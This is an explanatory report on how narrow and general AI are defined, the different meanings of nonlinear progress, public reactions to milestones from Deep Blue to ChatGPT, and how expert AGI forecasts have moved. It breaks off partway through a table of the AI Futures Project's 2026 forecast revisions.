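# Narrow AI successes, expectations of near-term AGI, and whether AI progress is nonlinear

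## What narrow AI, general AI and nonlinear progress mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as playing chess or translating a letter. When one of these systems does something most people thought a machine could not do, people soon ask whether AI that matches humans at everything is close behind. The answer depends partly on what success at one task reveals about ability at others, and partly on whether progress is predictable enough to estimate the remaining distance from the past record. Loose vocabulary confuses both debates. People who argue about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come often have different machines in mind, and two people who both call AI progress "nonlinear" may expect quite different futures.

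### Narrow and general systems

Narrow AI performs well on one task or a small family of tasks. The usual examples are Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Each played its game better than almost any person and could do nothing else. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that such machines have outdone people at complex calculation and information retrieval for decades, and that nobody took this as a sign of general intelligence.

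Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 while suggesting a title for another researcher's book. The definition leaves open, among other things, which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

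*Position*, an influential Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), defines AGI in terms of performance (how a system compares with skilled adults at a given task) and generality (the range of tasks over which it reaches that level). Performance runs from "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, through "Competent", at least the level of the median skilled adult, up to "Superhuman", better than everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, counts as superhuman narrow AI. A "Competent AGI" would match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think this level comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

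Large language models are hard to place in this scheme. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code, so they are far too broad to be narrow in the way Deep Blue was. When Morris and colleagues classified the models of 2023, they listed them both as "Emerging AGI" overall and as "Competent Narrow AI" for the few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, at which the models had reached that higher level. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that same year that the breadth of these models already made them AGI. Morris and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a system that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong has breadth without enough performance.

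Some writers therefore use a category between narrow AI and AGI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that can do a wide range of tasks, and warns against confusing it with AGI, a much stronger idea. Documents also differ on which systems are general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes AlphaFold 3 because scientists can adapt such models to several other problems in biology, although Morris and colleagues call an earlier version narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026) would replace the two-way split with five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

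Finer grades do not remove the main difficulty, which is that a language model can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured it by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. The paper divided cognition into ten abilities, gave each a weight of 10 percent, and set 100 percent as the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what it learns. A person as good at mathematics as GPT-5 could be expected to remember last week's meeting, but the model's mathematical ability did not come with that kind of memory.

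The 57 percent total depends on the choice of equal weights, and other weights would give a different number. It also doesn't mean that 57 percent of the work was done, since the missing abilities could prove much harder or much easier to build than the ones already in place. Developers have since released stronger models, but in April 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

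### How the definition moves the date

An AI timeline is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Changing the milestone changes the forecast date, sometimes by decades.

Legg's forecasts show how the expected date of AGI depends on its definition, because the same person gives different dates for different definitions. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, that would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must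 not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg stood by the 50 percent figure in September 2026 and called it premature to declare that AGI had been achieved, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done under whatever definition they had in mind.

Surveys show a much wider gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares two milestones from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047 and that labour would be fully automated by 2116, 69 years later. The two dates ought to be close together, because a job is a bundle of tasks and a machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. Much of the gap must therefore come from how people interpret the wording. On the forecasting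 website Metaculus, the median date for AGI in early 2026 was about 2033. Forecasting sites need questions that can be settled later, and Sarma and colleagues note that the Metaculus criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI.

Other definitions use financial tests instead of measuring ability directly. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that evaluates AI models, mentions two such tests, $100 billion in profits and 10 percent annual growth in the world economy. Both depend on customers, regulators and competitors as well as on what the machine can do. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. So a computer scientist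 who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Forecasts for AGI differ even among people who define it the same way. Hassabis uses one of the strictest definitions, which requires every human cognitive capability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity, as well as physical skill. In January 2026 he thought such a system was five to ten years away, and by October, Tom's Guide reported, he was speaking of two to three years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts the same definition but expects no AGI this decade. The two men disagree about the technology and how fast it is progressing.

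### Four meanings of "nonlinear"

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A trend is the line or curve that best fits those scores over time, and forecasters extend it into the future. Benchmarks are imperfect, partly because test questions leak into training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that a model that scores 90 percent on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. To track progress more broadly, researchers also combine many benchmarks into one score, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can finish.

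Linear progress adds the same amount every year, as in 1, 2, 3, 4. Anything else is nonlinear, so the word covers several patterns that have little in common. The table gives invented scores for four of them on an imaginary test with no maximum score.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
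| Acceleration | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 108 | 324 |
| Discontinuity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| S-curve | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

Steady exponential growth multiplies the score by the same factor each year, here by two. The yearly gains keep getting larger, but the scores form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a multiplication. This causes many needless arguments in which one person calls the pattern nonlinear and another says progress is exactly on trend, though both are describing the first row. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years over five decades, is a familiar real example.

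Acceleration is a lasting increase in the growth rate. In the second row, the score doubles each year until year 3 and triples each year after that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites DNA sequencing as a precedent, because new methods made it improve faster than a steady exponential between 2000 and 2020.

In the third row, a single advance lands far above the trend, which is called a discontinuity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures the size of a discontinuity in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* by counting how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. The climb from 4 to 64 would have taken four years at the old pace, but in the table it takes one. Afterwards the score goes back to doubling, from a higher base. AI Impacts finds a modest real example in computer chess, where the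 record jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of earlier progress.

An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off near a limit. The speed of passenger aircraft followed one, climbing quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then settling at around 500 knots.

All four rows are identical for the first three years, and the S-curve matches the exponential for one more year. In year 4, a forecaster who had only the scores could not tell which of those two curves progress would follow. A forecaster who prefers one needs a reason from outside the data, such as a known physical limit or a new source of investment.

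### Fast progress and sudden progress

An advance is discontinuous if it is far from the earlier trend, whatever its absolute size, though people often treat "discontinuous" as a synonym for "fast". The leap in the third row of the table is worth 60 points, but the steady exponential, if it continued, would gain 64 points in year 8 without any break in its pattern. A small advance can also be discontinuous. If a technology has improved by 1 percent a year for a century and then improves by 10 percent at once, that is a discontinuity of almost ten years, though hardly anyone outside the industry might notice.

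The distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress affects what people prepare for. AI Impacts thinks it would probably take a large discontinuity for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or for a single deployment of AI to matter more than all others. On a continuous path, rivals tend to hold systems that are nearly as good. But a short head start can still become a large lead if continuous progress is fast enough. With a doubling every year, a developer three months ahead of its competitors has a lead of about 19 percent. With a doubling every month, the same three months amount to a factor of eight, though progress is smooth in both cases. Similarly, AI Impacts points out that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each step comes a little sooner than the last, would not strictly be a discontinuity, but if it were fast enough it would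 look much like one to the people living through it.

A smooth trend can also take people by surprise. Someone who saw only the scores for years 1 and 2 in the first row, and assumed a gain of one point a year, would expect a score of 7 in year 7, but the actual score is 64. A system also often has to pass some threshold before it is useful. Suppose a translation program is worthless to customers if it scores below 50. Nobody buys it in year 6, when it scores 32, but it is used everywhere in year 7, when it scores 64. The improvement seems sudden to customers, even though the engineers who tracked the scores saw them double as they had every year before.

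Sometimes a particular skill improves suddenly while average performance rises steadily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

Whether AGI would arrive suddenly depends in part on how it is measured. If AGI is defined by a test that a system passes or fails, the number of AGIs in the world will go from zero to one on a single day, however gradual the progress beforehand. AI Impacts disregards jumps of this kind because the first example of anything produces one. The number of Xootr kick scooters, for instance, presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. For an important new technology, AI Impacts looks at whether some broader measure that already has a history, such as the ability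 to turn resources into profit, jumps at the same time.

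## How well-known AI successes changed public expectations

Deep Blue (1997), Watson (2011), AlphaGo (2016) and ChatGPT (2022) drew wide attention outside the field of AI. Newspapers are the best record of public reaction to the first three, because pollsters rarely asked about AI. Since 2017, researchers have also asked the public when they expect machines to match human ability. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, many Americans already gave early dates, and the surveys do not show that ChatGPT changed those dates much. Attitudes toward AI have changed more clearly, and have mostly become more negative.

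### From chess to Go

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, used the New York Times as a stand-in for public opinion. They extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from more than 3 million articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about the future of AI, and marked particular hopes and fears, such as better healthcare or loss of control. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The amount of coverage varied far more. It fell after 1987, when interest in the field collapsed in an "AI winter", reached its lowest point in 1995, and climbed steeply from late 2009.

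Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. The day after the first game, with the match still undecided, the Times reported that pundits were already calling it "another milestone in the inexorable advance of artificial intelligence". Chess was one of the subjects most closely tied to AI in the paper's coverage from 1995 to 1999. In the next five years the new subjects were drones, vacuum cleaners and dolls. Deep Blue did not start a lasting boom, and coverage of AI as a whole did not take off until twelve years after the match.

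Watson, an IBM computer that answered questions phrased in everyday language, beat two of the best champions of the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The press soon linked this success to medicine. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2013 article that goes in one sentence from the quiz victory to a research project meant to help Cleveland Clinic doctors make diagnoses with Watson's technology. This was a large step, because a patient's history is much messier than a quiz clue. IBM's medical business disappointed, and the company sold much of it in 2022. Watson's win also can't explain the boom in AI coverage, which had begun more than a year before the broadcast. Fast and Horvitz are unsure of the cause, but they note that the rise followed new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers on the field's long-term future.

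AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. The South Korean government took the result seriously enough to announce a fund of about 1 trillion won for AI research within days. Nobody can measure how far the match changed ordinary people's expectations without a poll from before it. The newspaper data stop two months after the match, and Fast and Horvitz wrote that opinion polls on AI were recent and that nobody had yet repeated them.

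The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of human control more than tripled between the 1980s and 2016, while complaints about slow progress became less common after a peak in 1988. Fast and Horvitz infer that more people believed dangerous AI might soon be possible, and they found a similar rise in comments on Reddit. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a journalist can report a physicist's warning without readers believing it. The articles were also labeled imprecisely, and when Fast and Horvitz checked the labels for military uses of AI, about one in five was wrong.

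### When people expect human-level AI

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported one of the first large American surveys to ask for dates. Its chapter on timelines, *High-level machine intelligence* (Center for the Governance of AI), reports that the median respondent in 2018 gave a 54 percent chance that machines would beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years. Respondents' pooled forecasts put the chance at 50 percent by 2026, decades earlier than AI researchers' pooled forecast at the time. A smaller pilot in 2017, with a simpler definition, also produced early dates. These short timelines came before ChatGPT, so it cannot have caused them. They may not reflect much confidence. The middle half of the answers for 2028 ranged from 30 to 70 percent, and people with no idea might also produce a median near 50.

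OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is one of the few with waves on both sides of that date. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes a main wave of 1,232 American adults in late 2021, a second of 1,169 in spring 2023, and a supplement of 1,099 that summer. Only the supplement asked about AGI, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Both main waves asked when AI would be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, which is different from being able to do people's work. The Sentience Institute's summary of the results, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, says Americans now expect sentient AI sooner, but the wording of that question changed between the waves, and Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the comparison.

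A better comparison comes from the polling company Public First, which asked Americans the same question in 2023 and 2024. In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) found that the share who expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s barely changed, from 56 to 55 percent, while the share who had used ChatGPT more than once rose from 20 to 35 percent.

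The company's next American poll, Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provide more recent results. The table compares the results and shows what each group of respondents had to predict the date of.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
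| Center for the Governance of AI, pilot | July 2017 | Americans recruited online | Computers with the intelligence of an average person | Median 44% chance by 2027, 62% by 2037 |
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2018 | 2,000 Americans | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Median 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 |
| Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | The first AGI; the first human-level AI | Medians of 2 years and 5 years, leaving out "never" |
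| Dupont and colleagues | 2024 | US adults | An AI "as smart as a human" | 55% by the end of the 2030s; 28% say it exists already |
| Public First | 2025 | Americans | AGI | Just over 21% before the end of the decade |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Public panel | AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert 8 hours or more | Median 2037 |

The rows do not form a trend because almost every one uses a different milestone. Some of the answers also suggest that respondents had little idea what the milestone was. In 2023 they expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although most definitions make the two nearly the same. The questionnaire defined "large language model" but not "AGI", so people had to guess what AGI meant from the name. In the 2024 poll, over 40 percent thought an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, while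 28 percent thought an AI that smart already existed. The 21 percent from 2025 presumably leaves out people who think AGI already exists, so it is not evidence of a sudden loss of confidence.

The 2026 result stands out because the public's date for the eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than the experts' median of 2030. A question about a particular kind of work may simply draw more cautious answers than one about being "as smart as a human". The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 over nine months in which AI systems improved quickly. These results count against the idea that the public overreacts to every new model.

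Progress in one field may also lead people to expect more in that field without convincing them that AGI is close. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found high expectations of medical advances within a fairly short time, which may reflect news of AI's successes in diagnosis. Respondents disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive.

### Expecting AGI and welcoming it

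"Optimism" about AI can mean believing that it will arrive soon or that it will do good, and people often hold one belief without the other. In the 2018 survey, the median respondent thought high-level machine intelligence more likely than not within a decade, but 34 percent expected it to be harmful on balance and only a little over a quarter expected it to be good. Thirty-one percent supported building it and 27 percent opposed it. The gap between the two kinds of optimism was wider five years later, when American adults in the AIMS supplement gave a median estimate of two years until AGI and 63 percent of them supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans.

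The public had mixed feelings about AI before ChatGPT. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found all four reactions in the title, in proportions that varied by country. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes American views as still mixed, much as they were in the university's 2022 report. Other pollsters have found that attitudes are worsening. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 70 percent of Americans called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 percent in 2024, but the share who thought it did more harm than good also rose. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) likewise reports that more Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty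 years than a positive one.

Expectations of change have risen at the same time. Fox News polled 1,004 registered voters around the start of March 2026 and found that 53 percent expected AI to change life "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43 percent in 2023. Another 34 percent expected "some" change. The question was about daily life, not AGI, and a person could expect to lose a job to software while thinking AGI impossible. These voters were not simply projecting their own experience forward, since a small majority said AI was not very useful, or not useful at all, in their daily lives.

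By autumn 2026 many Americans wanted AI development to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 percent said slowing it would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The same poll found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and 11 percent a positive one. The negative share had been 36 percent in August, but the change was within the margin of error. As the midterm elections approached, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

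In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 49 percent said the pace was too fast, 15 points lower than that 64 percent. Most of the apparent rise could come from how the pollsters handled uncertainty, because 19 percent of the 2023 respondents chose "not sure", while the AP-NORC figures leave almost no room for such an answer. Among people who gave an opinion in 2023, about 60 percent said "too fast".

Wanting to slow AI development doesn't imply doubt about the technology. Someone who expects AGI in two years has more reason to want a slowdown than someone who expects it in fifty. Optimism about how soon AGI will arrive can even reduce optimism about its safety, because people who expect a powerful machine sooner see less time to make it safe.

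### How firm the answers are

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely various predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". Of these adults, 64 percent thought it likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and 61 percent thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Because these figures add up to 125 percent, at least 25 percent of the sample must have thought both predictions likely. If the answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 39 percent.

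The two statements are compatible, since a machine could match people at every task without exceeding them at any. But that would be an odd outcome to expect, because a program that could do all human intellectual work would probably do much of it faster, and its owner could run thousands of copies. Respondents may also have taken "intelligence" to include more than ability at tasks, such as feeling or wisdom. "Somewhat likely", the most common answer to both questions, can mean little more than "I can imagine it". Only 22 percent called either prediction "very likely".

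Some 63 percent of respondents thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. By the same arithmetic, at least 24 percent believed both this and that AI would never surpass human intelligence, which is a sharper conflict. A majority accepted each prediction on the list, from AI helping to cure cancer (60 percent) to AI destroying humanity (53 percent). The answers for each prediction add up to about 100 percent without a "not sure" response, although 13 percent chose "not sure" when the same poll asked about AI's effect on humanity. People with no settled view had to pick a side, and many seem to have agreed with whichever prediction they were shown. The 64 percent is therefore weak evidence that two-thirds of Americans expect AGI. Asking people to choose between rival futures would be a better test.

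General attitudes towards AI are more stable, but many individuals change their minds. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers interviewed 1,241 Americans twice, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell only from 42 to 39 percent. People's first and second answers to that question had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 that the first answers didn't help predict the second. Opinions about when AGI will arrive are probably less stable, since most people have less reason to think about that question.

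### What might have caused the shifts

Researchers and commentators have suggested that public opinion changed because of people's own use of AI, the fluent language of chatbots, media coverage, and statements by AI companies. Some evidence supports parts of each explanation, but little of it concerns AGI timelines.

People who use AI more tend to have a higher opinion of it. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) found that people who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never did to rate it above humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. Among Annenberg's heavy users, 29 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29 percent a negative one, while among non-users 9 percent expected a positive effect and 54 percent a negative one. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, and the public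 became less warm toward AI as use spread. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 percent in the year to March 2026, a period in which several pollsters saw attitudes harden. Either use has a small effect on opinion or something else outweighed it.

The case that fluent language changed public expectations rests partly on experiments from the 1990s, which showed that people apply social habits such as politeness to computers. A program that talks well invites more of this. Yet Anthis and colleagues point out that people can treat computers socially without believing they are human-like. Their survey also provides no evidence that chatbots impressed people more than other AI did. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents in 2023 gave "robots/AIs" an average of 67 for thinking analytically and large language models 58. The two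 averages come from separate samples, but people would probably not have rated language models lower if ChatGPT's fluency had overwhelmed the public.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study of newspaper headlines that found more coverage of AI, and more negative coverage, after ChatGPT's launch. This is consistent with the public's increasingly negative mood about AI, but editors also respond to what worries their readers. The Sentience Institute has begun to study the effects of stories about AI, according to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026).

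Company statements are the least examined of the four. In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55 percent favoured one. It is unclear from these totals whether those who had heard the companies' warnings were more likely to agree with them. Even if they were, people who follow such news may have been worried already.

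A more general weakness of polls taken before and after an event is that other things happen in between. Between the two main AIMS waves, the share of Americans who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 51 to 59 percent. In those roughly sixteen months, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that large neural networks might be slightly conscious, Google fired an engineer who had argued that its chatbot was sentient, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and prominent researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Any of these could have raised the figure. So could a slow trend that began before 2021, because two waves are not enough to distinguish a steady rise from a sudden one.

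An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could recruit people who had never used a chatbot, randomly assign half of them to use one for a month, then give everyone the same definition of AGI and ask when they expect it. Any large difference between the groups would come from using the chatbot, not from the kind of person who chooses to use AI. Measuring the effect of news would require a separate experiment, since both groups would hear the same headlines.

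## How experts' forecasts of AGI moved, and how accurate they were

AI researchers have predicted human-level machines since the 1950s, and the founders of the field gave dates that were much too early. By 2016 a typical researcher expected such machines in the second half of this century. Forecasts have since moved earlier, slowly at first and then very fast, and in 2026 some well-known forecasters changed theirs to within a year or two. Nobody can check those dates yet, but the same people, or people like them, have also predicted test scores, company revenues and mathematical discoveries, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

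### The first forecasts

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. The next year Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. Both happened, but they took about four times as long as Simon expected.

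Simon's forecast for general ability was less accurate. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Both had seen computers do things that educated people find hard, and expected the rest of human abilities to follow.

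In 1966 a committee advising the American government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had failed to deliver what its supporters had promised, and the government cut support at most universities. A second boom, in the 1980s, relied on programs that applied rules written by human specialists, and it ended in the AI winter after 1987.

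Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions whose dates had not yet arrived by 2012 were similar to those that had already failed. A date about 20 years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is near enough to interest people but too far off to be checked soon.

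The record exaggerates the bias towards early dates, however. A forecast made in 1970 for the year 2050 cannot be proved too early until 2050, so only forecasts for dates up to 2012 could have failed by then. The collection also favours people who made striking predictions, since those were more likely to be written down.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids some of this selection because everyone who published at the same conferences gets the same question. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and various colleagues have surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the fourth, which Grace's team ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

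The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to judge when this would be feasible, even if no one adopted it, and ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent. Some respondents answered a separate question about when machines could perform every occupation.

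| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI to do every task moved by one year. It then moved 13 years earlier in the roughly fifteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier the year after. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024. The forecast date for AI to do every occupation moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier. Swings that large suggest that few respondents had a firm view of when this would happen.

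The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones, so the wider sample does not explain the 13-year shift. Changes in expectations about particular skills do not explain it either, because they were much smaller. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Compared with 2016, researchers in 2023 expected AGI sooner but gave later dates for 15 of 18 individual tasks.

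For the survey's fourth wave, the researchers emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. The respondents probably include too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. The results were also 21 months old when they came out.

### Why tasks and jobs give different dates

The two dates in the table were 56 years apart in the December 2024 survey and more than 60 years apart in earlier waves, even though a job is only a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they describe differences between the questions that could explain much of it.

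People who received the question about occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to go and predicted a date for it, before giving a date for all occupations. People who received the task question did no such exercise and were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Somebody who has just pictured a priest or a nursery teacher will probably choose a later year than somebody who has read a one-sentence definition about "tasks".

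How a question is worded has a large effect on forecasts, even when the milestone stays the same. Half of the respondents gave the chance of reaching the milestone within a fixed number of years, such as ten or twenty. The other half gave the year in which the chance would reach a fixed level, such as 50 percent. In 2023, machines that beat humans at every task were forecast to be 34 years away under the first method and 17 under the second.

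The headline date of 2047 therefore came from averaging two groups' very different answers to what should have been the same question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and job questions and stating a range. On that approach, surveyed experts gave a 20 percent chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. This range describes the researchers' answers better than a single year does.

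### Other panels of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Its spring 2026 survey used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercial system would have to outperform 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

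The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI of this kind would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the date by which experts gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving would be in the late 2050s. That is later than the date in the 2024 researcher survey, even though AI progressed rapidly for more than a year between the two and this definition of AGI excludes physical work.

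To settle such questions, LEAP asks whether most panel members will agree that AGI exists, so the forecast is partly about other people's opinions. Readers can easily miss this. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented an earlier LEAP result as a 23 percent probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23 percent of panel members would say the world most resembled that scenario. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction.

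Forecasts come much earlier under a looser definition of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Twenty-two percent said AGI already existed, and another 44 percent expected it within five years. But 52 percent said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent must have thought both that a breakthrough was necessary and that AGI was at most five years off. That is possible, but it is a bold expectation. The sample is also too small to support strong conclusions about the field.

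### Revisions in public during 2026

Surveys record changes in opinion but rarely the reasons for them. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, explains its revisions as it makes them. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. For most of 2026 its main milestone was the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November it switched to the "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The table shows the dates by which two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

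| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
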